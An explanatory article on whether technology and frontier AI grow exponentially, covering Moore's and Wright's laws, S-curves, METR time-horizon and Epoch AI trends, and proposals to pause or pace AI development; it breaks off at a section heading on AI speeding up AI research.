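# Exponential Technology Growth and Whether Regulation or Industry Can Check It

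## What does it mean to say that technology grows exponentially and cannot be stopped?

Exponential growth is growth by a constant factor in each equal period of time. Many technologies have improved in roughly this way for decades. The best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Researchers have since drawn similar curves for artificial intelligence (AI), and many people have concluded from them that its advance can't be stopped, whether by governments, the companies that build it or the workers it may replace.

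Most of the argument now concerns frontier AI, the most capable AI models at a given time, and the compute behind it. Compute is either the calculation used to train or run the models or the chips that perform it. The main frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, which Elon Musk founded.

### Doubling times and S-curves

An exponentially growing quantity doubles over a fixed period, called its doubling time. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year grows to 2, 4, 8 and 16, and reaches 1,024 after ten years. Over a time t, a quantity with doubling time T grows by a factor of 2^(t/T). On a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor, exponential growth appears as a straight line, and a shorter doubling time makes the line steeper.

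*Electricity in international comparison* (2025) points out that people are bad at grasping this kind of growth. The doubling time matters more than intuition suggests. Over six years, a quantity that doubles every two years grows 8-fold, one that doubles every year grows 64-fold, and one that doubles every seven months grows about 1,250-fold.

The seven-month figure comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes successfully half the time. METR (2026) put the doubling time of this measure at 196 days over 2019 to 2025, which it rounds to seven months, and at 89 days for models released since 2024. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) extends the seven-month trend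 to project AI systems over 1,000 times as capable within six years. This projection counts a task a thousand times longer as a thousandfold gain in capability, which is more a choice of measure than a finding.

Nothing physical doubles forever. Growth that reaches a limit is usually modelled as an S-curve, which looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. The most common form, the logistic curve, follows the equation y′ = k · y · (1 − y/L), where y is the quantity, y′ the speed at which it grows, k the growth rate and L the ceiling. While y is tiny compared with L, the term in brackets is almost 1, so the equation is close to y′ = k · y, which describes exponential growth. Growth speeds up until y reaches half the ceiling, then slows towards zero as y nears L and the term in brackets shrinks.

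The table follows three quantities that start at 1 and, to begin with, double every period.

| Period | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 10,000 | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| 6 | 64 | 63.6 | 60.2 |
| 8 | 256 | 250 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 2,906 | 804 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 6,210 | 943 |

After six doublings the lowest column is only 6 per cent below the highest. Real measurements have much larger errors than that. In January 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. Measurements that imprecise couldn't reliably distinguish the columns at period 8 either, although by then one of the three quantities is two periods from its turning point.

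Better early data don't necessarily show where exponential growth will level off. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) constructed S-curves that grow at the full exponential rate until they reach half their ceiling and only then begin to slow. Such curves with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 are identical until the lowest begins to slow. Even infinitely many perfect measurements before that point could not tell them apart, because early data reflect the growth rate, and the ceiling affects the data only once growth slows.

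Forecasters have long struggled to predict when growth will level off. In 1956 Hubbert predicted that oil production would peak around 1970 in the United States and between 1985 and 2000 worldwide. Many forecasts of an imminent global peak followed, but production kept rising, even though everyone could reasonably assume that the oil in the ground was finite. Sandberg and colleagues found that such forecasts typically place the turning point too close to the date of the forecast. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, reports the same bias in the fitting procedure, which flattens the curve as early and as low as its constraints allow. The review advises favouring the fit with the highest ceiling.

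*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's data on models released up to November 2025 and found that the turning point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. The best models that summer had time horizons of around 100 minutes, and a logistic curve turns at half its ceiling, so the fit implied a ceiling of between three and four hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was already above five hours, though with the wide interval just given, and by May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The paper used its curve to show how fragile the exponential one was, not as a firm forecast, and said explicitly that data alone can't rule out either. METR agrees, and declines to fit logistic curves because small differences in the early data produce very different ceilings.

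So the certainty that growth must end somewhere is worth very little to anyone who needs to know when.

### What "unstoppable" can mean

Someone who calls a technology unstoppable may mean that the trend will continue, that nobody is able to stop it, or that nobody will choose to stop it. People switch between these meanings without noticing, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

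A curve of technical progress records what people did. It can support a forecast that the trend will continue if they keep doing it, but not the claim that the trend cannot be stopped. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* reports that the compute used to train frontier models doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024. It grew because companies kept paying for it. Extending the curve assumes that they will go on paying, so citing the extended curve as proof that nobody could withhold the money or the chips would be circular.

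Whether the trend can be stopped depends on who is trying to stop it. A single company can stop its own work but not anyone else's. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to do safety and security work. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Only the first reason bears on feasibility, and only because it presumes that other countries would carry on.

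In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who publishes as thezvi, read "infeasible" as referring to a pause by Anthropic or by the United States without China. He wanted Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if it included every relevant party. The answer would show whether feasibility is the main issue. If Amodei would welcome a universal pause, the obstacle is coordination, which people can work on.

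The remaining claim is a prediction that nobody will choose to stop. It is a claim about motives, and it needs scrutiny partly because some of the people making it benefit from it. Nir Eisikovits (2024), in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, connects it to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it, and observes that companies selling AI profit when customers believe AI is inevitable. The prediction can still be right, and Eisikovits grants that the argument has real force in national security, where each country fears the others' weapons. His example of a change of course is the American school districts that banned phones after years in which smartphones had seemed a fact of life, though these bans limited the use of phones without stopping phones from getting better.

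### Pausing, slowing and capping

Pausing an exponential trend, slowing it and capping it would have quite different effects. The table shows the time horizon in hours for a model whose horizon starts at one hour and would otherwise double every seven months.

| Months from now | Unchecked | One-year pause, then the old rate | Doubling time stretched to 14 months | Ceiling of 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
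| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 3.3 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 24 | 10.8 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 8 |
| 36 | 35 | 10.8 | 5.9 | 8 |
| 48 | 116 | 35 | 10.8 | 8 |

With a seven-month doubling time, the one-year pause forgoes a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3. Growth then resumes at the old rate, so the factor stays at 3.3 and every later milestone arrives one year late. On a logarithmic scale, the line moves twelve months to the right and keeps its slope. The size of the factor depends heavily on the doubling time. With METR's 89-day doubling time, the same pause would forgo a factor of about 17.

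A slower growth rate makes the line less steep. In the first year it holds the quantity back less than the pause does. After two years both have held it back equally, and from then on the slower rate leaves the quantity further below the unchecked trend every month. A ceiling has no effect until the quantity reaches it, and then keeps the line flat for as long as the ceiling lasts.

The clean shift in the pause column depends on nobody getting ahead during the pause, which is doubtful. In *How to pace the US frontier*, AI Futures Project, a group that makes forecasts and policy proposals about AI, suggests one way to enforce a pause: require companies to spend all their compute on serving outside customers. The group sees two main weaknesses in this approach. Companies might stockpile training data for later, and engineers would keep making existing models cheaper to run. Growth could then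 be faster than before for a while after the pause and make up part of the lost year.

Current proposals use all of these tools, often under the single name of pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. With a seven-month doubling time, a six-week pause forgoes growth by a factor of only about 1.15. Amodei nonetheless called the delay very substantial, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and six weeks can use up much of a lead.

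Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to improve later models. Because the wait recurs with every such model, it slows the rate of growth, though only mildly. If each generation took seven months and brought one doubling, two extra weeks per generation would lower the yearly growth factor from about 3.3 to just over 3. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the wait could grow over time. AI Futures Project would go much further and let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

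OpenAI has proposed "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability, may outstrip people. Developers could pass each limit only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. Raising the limits on a fixed timetable would amount to slowing growth, but when each increase depends on proof of safety, nobody can know in advance how long growth would stay flat.

Another possible check is to withhold finished models from the public. A 2026 opinion piece in Observer argues for treating AI models like new drugs, with research and investment continuing but each model tested before release. Musk holds a similar view. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that he thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities. Restricting release may prevent a good deal of misuse, but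 it doesn't slow the growth of capabilities. It also wouldn't prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors with little or no human involvement, because that would happen inside the companies before any release.

### Who might do the checking

Governments are the obvious candidates to slow a technology, since only they can bind every company in their territory. AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require its companies to slow AI development today with essentially no further preparation. But the government may not be willing to do so, since President Trump came out against AI guardrails soon after Amodei first called for slower progress.

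Developers can act sooner and without a law, but whoever goes first puts itself at a disadvantage. OpenAI said its September pause hurt it competitively, and complained of making safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories hold themselves to comparable standards. People who stand to lose from a technology may also resist it, as handweavers resisted mechanical looms in the early nineteenth century. Eisikovits notes that advocates of AI still cite the handweavers as a warning against resistance. People in that position rarely control the technology, but they can refuse to work with it, strike, sue or vote.

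In 2026 AI developers reopened the question. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reported that Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him within days. Anthropic could take the first step of Amodei's plan alone, by giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. The other steps require companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, some of which would be legally difficult without government support, and require coordination with authoritarian governments.

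## Do technologies in general improve exponentially?

Many technologies have improved exponentially for decades, though at very different rates, and some have hardly improved at all. Limits on production or research would slow progress if costs fall because of the work people put in, but would achieve little if costs fall simply because time passes. The chip industry is a good place to start looking for the cause, because its members wrote down their targets.

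### How a forecast became a target

Gordon Moore's April 1965 forecast, published while he was running research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, was mainly about cost. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of silicon and packaging over more of them, but beyond some point too many chips come out faulty and the cost per component rises again. At any given time, then, a certain number of components per chip makes each one cheapest. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, put that number at 50 and noted that it had been doubling roughly every year. He saw no reason for this to change for at least ten years, which implied 65,000 components by 1975. His trend line ran through five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

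Ten years later, Moore (1975) reported in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* that the doubling had continued, and worked out where it came from. Chips had become about 65,000 times as complex since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for a factor of about 32, or about 640 together. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", which meant wasting less of the chip's surface. By 1975 designers had little waste left to remove, so he expected cleverness to contribute only one more factor of four and the doubling time to lengthen to two years by the end of the decade.

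Intel could keep to this schedule only if other companies developed the materials and machines in time. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (Lécuyer, 2020) describes how Moore and his closest associates promoted the law across the industry for that reason, and how they set up the national and later international roadmaps that fixed the pace of innovation. The historian Cyrus Mody explains in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore’s Law?* that other firms adopted the schedule because making a new chip involves many interdependent steps. The firms responsible for those steps can't fully see each other's plans, so they need a common target years in advance. Moore grew comfortable with the phrase "Moore's law" once it had become "something that almost drove the semiconductor industry", as he is quoted in Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*.

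The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued in *Knowing Machines* that technological trends are partly self-fulfilling prophecies. They last partly because engineers and investors expect them to. His main case was the supercomputer. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, the industry broadly agreed on how quickly these machines would get faster, for example tenfold every five years. The designer of the ETA 10 told MacKenzie that he had started from the decision that it must be ten times as fast as its predecessor. A chip expert told him to expect components about four times as fast, so he made up the remaining factor of 2.5 by running several processors in parallel. The expected rate also held designers back, because a machine that exceeded it would have cost more and been more likely to fail.

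MacKenzie thought the same mechanism sustained trends that many of the people involved disliked. Firms mechanised because they assumed their rivals would. Some people feared more accurate nuclear missiles, which make a first strike more tempting, but believed arms control couldn't stop the improvement and so did not oppose it. He argued that their silence helped make it possible.

MacKenzie's evidence on supercomputers relied heavily on one designer's account, and he complained that hardly anyone had studied what lay behind Moore's law. Later work by Lécuyer and Mody fills much of that gap and largely supports him. This doesn't mean that any target would have worked. MacKenzie accepted that the material world limits which prophecies can come true. Mody notes that the writer Kevin Kelly goes further, arguing that the materials themselves set the pace of Moore's law and that people can do little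 to change it.

### Chip progress in 2025 and 2026

Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026), in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials*, wrote in January that gains in chip scaling, power consumption and cost had "slowed to a crawl". Chip makers still have shared targets, and AI has brought them more demand than they can meet, so expectation and money were apparently not enough to sustain the old pace.

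In the chip industry's first decades, each new node, or generation of manufacturing process, shrank lengths on the chip by about 30 per cent. That doubled the number of transistors in a given area and cut the cost of each by 20 to 30 per cent a year, according to TechInsights' *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore*. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's leading chips, began production on its N2 node in late 2025 and plans to start on A14 in 2028. Ohara (2026) reported in *TSMCも次世代「CFET」の全貌を披露！* that A14 will pack logic circuits 23 per cent more densely than N2. At that rate, density takes eight to ten years to double. TSMC (2026) promises that the node after that, due in 2029, will save a further 6 per cent in area.

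Memory has done worse. The cost per byte of DRAM, a computer's main memory, has been flat for over a decade, according to *The Future of Memory* (2025). The paper slightly overstates the problem with SRAM, the fast memory built into processors, when it reports that chip makers can no longer shrink SRAM cells. TSMC and Intel both say their newest processes raise SRAM density by a little under 20 per cent, according to *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, a forum post reviewing its author's 2021 forecasts. But TSMC's previous generation brought no improvement in SRAM density.

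Transistors have also stopped getting cheaper. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimated that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 to make on TSMC's N5 node and will cost about $11 on its coming A16 node. The $11 is the middle of a wide range, and he is more confident that the cost will rise than he is in the exact figure. TechInsights' *Moore's Law broken?* explains why the cost can rise. Prices that rise 4 per cent a year rise 8.2 per cent over two years, so a new node that raises density by only 7 per cent in that time makes each transistor more expensive, even before counting the extra complexity of the process.

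Buyers of AI chips have nonetheless been getting more for their money. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that performance per dollar has risen by about 49 per cent a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. The estimate uses theoretical peak performance, and the rise came in a spurt when buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The progress is still real, and much of it comes from devoting more of each chip to the calculations AI needs. Companies also combine more silicon in each package. TSMC already makes packages 5.5 times as large as the area its machines can print in one exposure, and it plans packages 14 times that area for 2028.

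A single industry can therefore show one trend that has stalled and another that is still exponential, depending on what one measures. Bajarin thinks the leading edge would have hit a much harder limit without AI customers willing to pay for expensive transistors. The industry also still plans further shrinking. *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (Shilov, 2026) reports the latest plans from imec, a Belgian research centre, which rely on the CFET, a design that stacks the two types of transistor on top of each other. *CMOS 2.0* (2025) reports that no proposed design beyond the CFET seems able to keep the shrinking going.

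### Does time or production bring costs down?

Moore's law has a calendar in it. A rival account, almost thirty years older, replaces the calendar with experience. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright found that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. As a formula, Wright's law is

C(x) = C1 · x^(−b)

where x is cumulative production (every unit made so far), C(x) the cost of the latest unit, C1 the cost of the first, and b a constant that sets how quickly costs fall. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), and the percentage fall per doubling is the learning rate.

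With a learning rate of 20 per cent, 2^(−b) is 0.8 and b is about 0.32. If the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64 and the eighth about $51. The 1,024th, after ten doublings, costs about $10.70. Early doublings come faster than later ones because going from one thousand units to two thousand takes only a thousand more units, while going from one million to two million takes a million more. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) notes that Wright looked only at better ways of making a fixed design. Later researchers applied his formula to whole families of products, so their learning rates also include the effects of research and redesign.

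Wright's law and Moore's law seem to disagree about what causes progress, but data often can't tell them apart. Devendra Sahal showed why in 1979. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, so that x(t) = x0 · e^(gt). Putting this into Wright's formula gives

C(t) = C1 · x0^(−b) · e^(−bgt)

which is an exponential fall in cost over time at rate b · g. With a 20 per cent learning rate and production growing 40 per cent a year, cost falls by about 10 per cent a year, and a chart of cost against time is a perfectly straight line on a logarithmic scale. Somebody looking at that chart could easily conclude that the calendar was doing the work.

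*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer, Bui and Trancik, 2013) tested six proposed laws against cost and production records for 62 technologies. It used hindcasting, which means fitting a law to the data up to a past date and comparing its forecast with what followed. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Production had tended to grow exponentially, so the two laws gave nearly the same forecasts, as Sahal had predicted. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports a similarly slight advantage for Wright's law, and finds that when one law is badly wrong, the other is usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

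How wrong are such forecasts likely to be? Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it falls by an average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. Leaving aside a correction for shocks that are correlated from year to year, the expected squared error of a forecast is roughly

K² · (τ + τ²/m)

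where K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ the number of years ahead and m the number of years of past data. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from having misjudged the trend. Take a technology whose cost falls 10 per cent a year, with shocks of about 10 per cent and twenty years of data. The trend would cut its cost to 35 per cent of today's level in ten years, but a forecast that far ahead would typically be out by a factor of about 1.5 either way. The direction is fairly safe and the size is not. Hindcasts on 53 technologies matched the predicted spread of errors well.

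The 53 technologies were not a random sample, because Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant. Researchers also tend to keep long cost records for products that succeeded, so even the 66 probably improved more than technologies in general. Commodities can behave differently. For example, *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) found that in more than a century of American data, the price of coal fluctuated rather than falling steadily.

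Separating the effects of time and production on cost requires a case where production did not grow smoothly. In peacetime there is a further difficulty, because a fall in price can itself raise sales, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. The Second World War avoids both problems, because the American government's military orders rose sharply and then fell for reasons that had little to do with cost. In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) assembled an unusually large collection of wartime records and found that growing experience and progress from outside the production line contributed roughly equally to the fall in costs. In a summary for INET Oxford, an economics research institute, they took this as support for lowering the cost of critical technologies by buying more of them.

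The same finding implies that producing less of something slows its improvement. The table shows a product's cost after ten years, relative to 100 today, if it has a 20 per cent learning rate and its output has been growing 40 per cent a year. The last column attributes half of the past decline in cost to experience and half to time, as the wartime result suggests.

| Output over the next ten years | Only production matters | Only time matters | Half and half |
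|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 40% a year | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| Stays at today's level | 65 | 34 | 47 |
| Stops | 100 | 34 | 58 |

All three columns would have fitted the past equally well, so we can't tell from a smooth historical curve what a limit would do. In the half-and-half case, holding output at today's level puts the product about three years behind schedule after ten years, which is a substantial delay but far from a halt.

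The equal split comes from wartime factories in the 1940s, and nobody has shown that it applies to chips or software. "Time" in these models stands for everything that improves a product other than making more of it, such as research, better materials and machines from other industries. These improvements also depend on people's work, so cuts in research funding would affect them, even though a limit on the product's output would not.

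### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a much stronger claim in his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He argued that progress feeds on itself because people use each generation of tools to build the next. He also argued that successful technologies attract more money, which raises the rate of exponential growth. He expected the twenty-first century to produce roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

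Kurzweil accounts for S-curves by arguing that every method eventually reaches its limits, and that the pressure to replace it produces a new method with its own S-curve. His best evidence is the amount of calculation that $1,000 could buy, which kept rising during the twentieth century as engineers moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and finally integrated circuits. On this view, the difficulty of shrinking transistors further is only the end of the fifth method.

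Kurzweil tried to show that acceleration goes back to the origin of life by plotting milestones such as the first cells, the first tools and the computer. He compared how long ago each one happened with the gap before the next, and on logarithmic scales the points fall close to a straight line that heads towards the present. The biologist PZ Myers objected that Kurzweil had picked events to fit. Even a fair list would produce a similar line, because people remember the recent past in more detail. Listing one turning point from ten thousand years ago, one from a thousand, one from a hundred and one from ten gives the same line, and would have done so in 1800 too. The computing data don't have this flaw, but they don't form one smooth curve either. The economist William Nordhaus (2007) found a major break in the trend around the Second World War, with far faster progress afterwards.

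Theodore Modis, a physicist who had compiled some of the milestones Kurzweil used, argued that natural growth processes in general follow S-curves. If the objection is only that everything levels off, it is weaker than it looks, since Kurzweil agrees that each method does and nobody can tell the final ceiling from early data. The dispute is over whether a new method always arrives in time to replace the old one, and in some cases none has. In The Technium, Kelly recalls a 1950s curve of top vehicle speeds that correctly pointed to a Moon landing decades earlier than even enthusiasts expected. Then the trend stopped. The Apollo 10 astronauts set a speed record in 1969 that stood for more than half a century. Physics allows much faster flight, but governments saw little reason to pay for it.

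### More research for the same growth

If progress fed on itself as Kurzweil described, each further gain should need less human effort. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) found the reverse in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They defined a technology's growth rate as research productivity multiplied by research effort, which they measured as research spending divided by the wage of a skilled researcher. Transistor counts grew by a steady 35 per cent or so a year, but by 2014 the effort behind that growth was 18 times as large as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in chips had therefore fallen by a factor of 18, or nearly 7 per cent a year. They also found that research productivity had declined in crop yields and medicine, and estimated that it halves about every 13 years for the American economy as a whole.

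Bloom and colleagues count every doubling of a chip's transistors as equal progress, because economic growth is a percentage. One could object that researchers today each add vastly more transistors than their predecessors did, since doubling a chip with a thousand transistors adds a thousand and doubling one with a billion adds a billion. But percentages are the right measure for a question about exponential trends, because staying on a straight line on a logarithmic scale means achieving the same percentage increase every year. Chip companies kept up with Moore's law by expanding research exponentially as well, with effort doubling about every ten years.

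Drug development has become less productive despite extra spending and better tools. Scannell, Blanckley, Boldon and Warrington (2012) counted new medicines approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. The number halved about every nine years from 1950, falling around 80-fold by 2010. They called this trend Eroom's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards. Meanwhile, the industry's tools improved rapidly, and DNA sequencing had become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s.

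Their explanations include stricter regulators and past success, since a new drug must beat good, cheap drugs that already exist. They also suspected that companies had relied too heavily on screening huge numbers of molecules quickly, which technology had made cheap but which may not have been the step limiting drug discovery. The decline stopped around 2010, and approvals per dollar then rose somewhat. Scannell and other colleagues later credited much of the improvement to better evidence about which biological targets matter in disease, which helped companies abandon bad candidates earlier.

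## How fast is AI improving, and how long can the growth last?

Chip companies kept to Moore's law by doubling their research effort about every ten years. AI companies have doubled the compute used to train their largest models about every five months. But compute is an input, and people who call AI's growth exponential may mean growth in something else, such as the computing power that chip makers sell, models' test scores or the length of task a model can finish. These quantities grow at very different rates, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, a widely used summary of test scores, doesn't grow exponentially.

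### Training compute and chip sales

Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026, puts its growth for frontier language models at 5-fold a year since 2020, a doubling time of 5.2 months. Companies achieved this by running more and better chips at once and training for longer. The cost of training has risen about 3.5-fold a year, while chip performance per dollar has risen about 1.49-fold a year. Together these give growth of about 5.2-fold a year, so higher spending accounts for roughly three-quarters of the rise on a logarithmic scale.

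The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter measures how much new capacity the world is getting to train and run models. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly sales, measured in computing power, have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 they grew roughly 6-fold, as demand surged after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and Nvidia's H100 chip came onto the market. Over three years, growth at the 2023 rate would have multiplied quarterly sales by 216, compared with about 16 at the later rate. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had booked no sales of its new Rubin chips by July.

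Growth looks faster when measured by the work chips can do for AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li compared all the AI chips sold up to mid-2026 with all those sold up to a year earlier. Total peak performance had grown 2.6-fold, but the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold. An agent keeps a very long text in memory and adds a little to it at each step, so fast memory matters as much as raw arithmetic. Nvidia's Blackwell chips handle this far better than the chips before them.

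The 4.6-fold figure is a calculation of what the chips could do. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the estimate, reports that when researchers checked the calculation with the Kimi K3 model, the best Blackwell chips managed only about half the calculated workload. Growth in total capacity should also slow towards 3.3-fold a year, because chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added only 3.3 times as much capacity for agents as those sold a year earlier. The next generation will probably bring a smaller improvement too. The best Blackwell chip can run about eight times as many agents as the H200, while Epoch AI expects Rubin to improve on Blackwell by a factor of about 2.2.

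### Why a straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index is not an exponential

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines an AI model's scores on many tests into one number. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) 150. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year, while models without this ability have improved by about 6.

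A score that rises 14 points every year is growing linearly, so it makes a straight line on an ordinary axis, whereas exponential growth is straight only on a logarithmic one. Converting the points into percentages doesn't help, because the scale's zero is arbitrary, as it is with degrees Celsius. Fourteen points is 11 per cent of 130, but if Epoch AI had fixed the same two models at 30 and 50, the same progress would be 47 per cent of 30.

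The points do have a meaning, which comes from the statistical model behind the index. Roughly, a model with capability C scores

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

on a test of difficulty D, where p is the share of the test it gets right and a sets how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), are then e^(a(C − D)), so each extra point multiplies the odds by the same factor. Suppose a is 0.1 and models gain 14 points a year. A score of 20 per cent on one test becomes 50 per cent a year later, then 80, then 94. The odds grow exponentially, the score follows an S-curve and the index rises in a straight line, all from the same progress. Anyone who asks whether AI capability is growing exponentially therefore has to say on which scale.

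A change in the slope is easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on where the zero is set. Epoch AI found that the best score rose almost twice as fast in the two years from April 2024 as it had before. A separate Epoch AI analysis tested four measures of progress and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, including the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The best fit used separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models, with the reasoning line rising two to three times as steeply. Several other accelerating curves also fitted individual measures well, so Epoch AI declined to give a precise growth rate.

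### How METR measures a time horizon

Most AI tests soon stop being useful because models score close to 100 per cent, and scores on the harder tests that replace them cannot be compared with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR avoided this problem by ranking tasks from different tests by how long they take a human expert. METR's original collection ranged from steps in software work that take a few seconds to research problems that take eight hours.

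METR has each model attempt the tasks and then fits a curve to its successes and failures, broadly of the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, p(t) the model's chance of success and b a measure of how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is exactly one half, so h is the time horizon. If h is one hour and b is 1, the model succeeds at 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks and 20 per cent of four-hour tasks. The hour refers to the person's time, and the model may finish much sooner. METR then plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale, and the slope of the line gives the doubling time.

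In January 2026 METR revised its collection and called the result Time Horizon 1.1. The table compares the trends before and after the revision. The last two columns give the yearly growth factor, 2^(365/T), for each doubling time of T days.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly factor, old tasks | Yearly factor, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 | 3.6 |
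| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | 10 | 17 |

The figures for 2019 onwards agree partly because METR reused its old results for the three oldest models instead of testing them again. For the later periods, a different choice of tasks changed the estimated growth rate a great deal. METR says the new tasks lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4, by 35 and 57 per cent, and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent. Lowering the early points and raising the late ones makes the line steeper. METR thinks that the two sets of tasks differ slightly in difficulty and that the new one is better, but it has no fixed rule for choosing tasks.

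METR's interval for the doubling time is also wide. For models released since 2023, it runs from 107 to 161 days, which means growth of between 4.8-fold and 10.6-fold a year. METR gets such ranges by repeatedly resampling the tasks and attempts at random and refitting the curve. Much of the uncertainty comes from the long tasks, which matter most for recent models. The revised collection has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

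The same shortage explains METR's warning in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and a strong enough model fails very few. The timing of the warning also fits the trend. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of just over five hours in November 2025, and at a doubling time of 89 days, models would have reached 16 hours in April 2026. Since then, it has not been possible to tell from METR's public collection whether the trend continues.

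The ECI offers a rough check on the steeper rates. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 125.8 points and had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, while GPT-5 scored 150 and had a horizon of 214 minutes. The time horizon doubled nearly six times as the score rose 24 points, or about once every four points. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year implies that the time horizon grows about 11-fold a year, which lies between METR's estimates for 2023 onwards and for 2024 onwards. This conversion uses only two models, each with a wide margin of error, but it suggests that the ECI's linear rise and the exponential growth in time horizons describe much the same progress.

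### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

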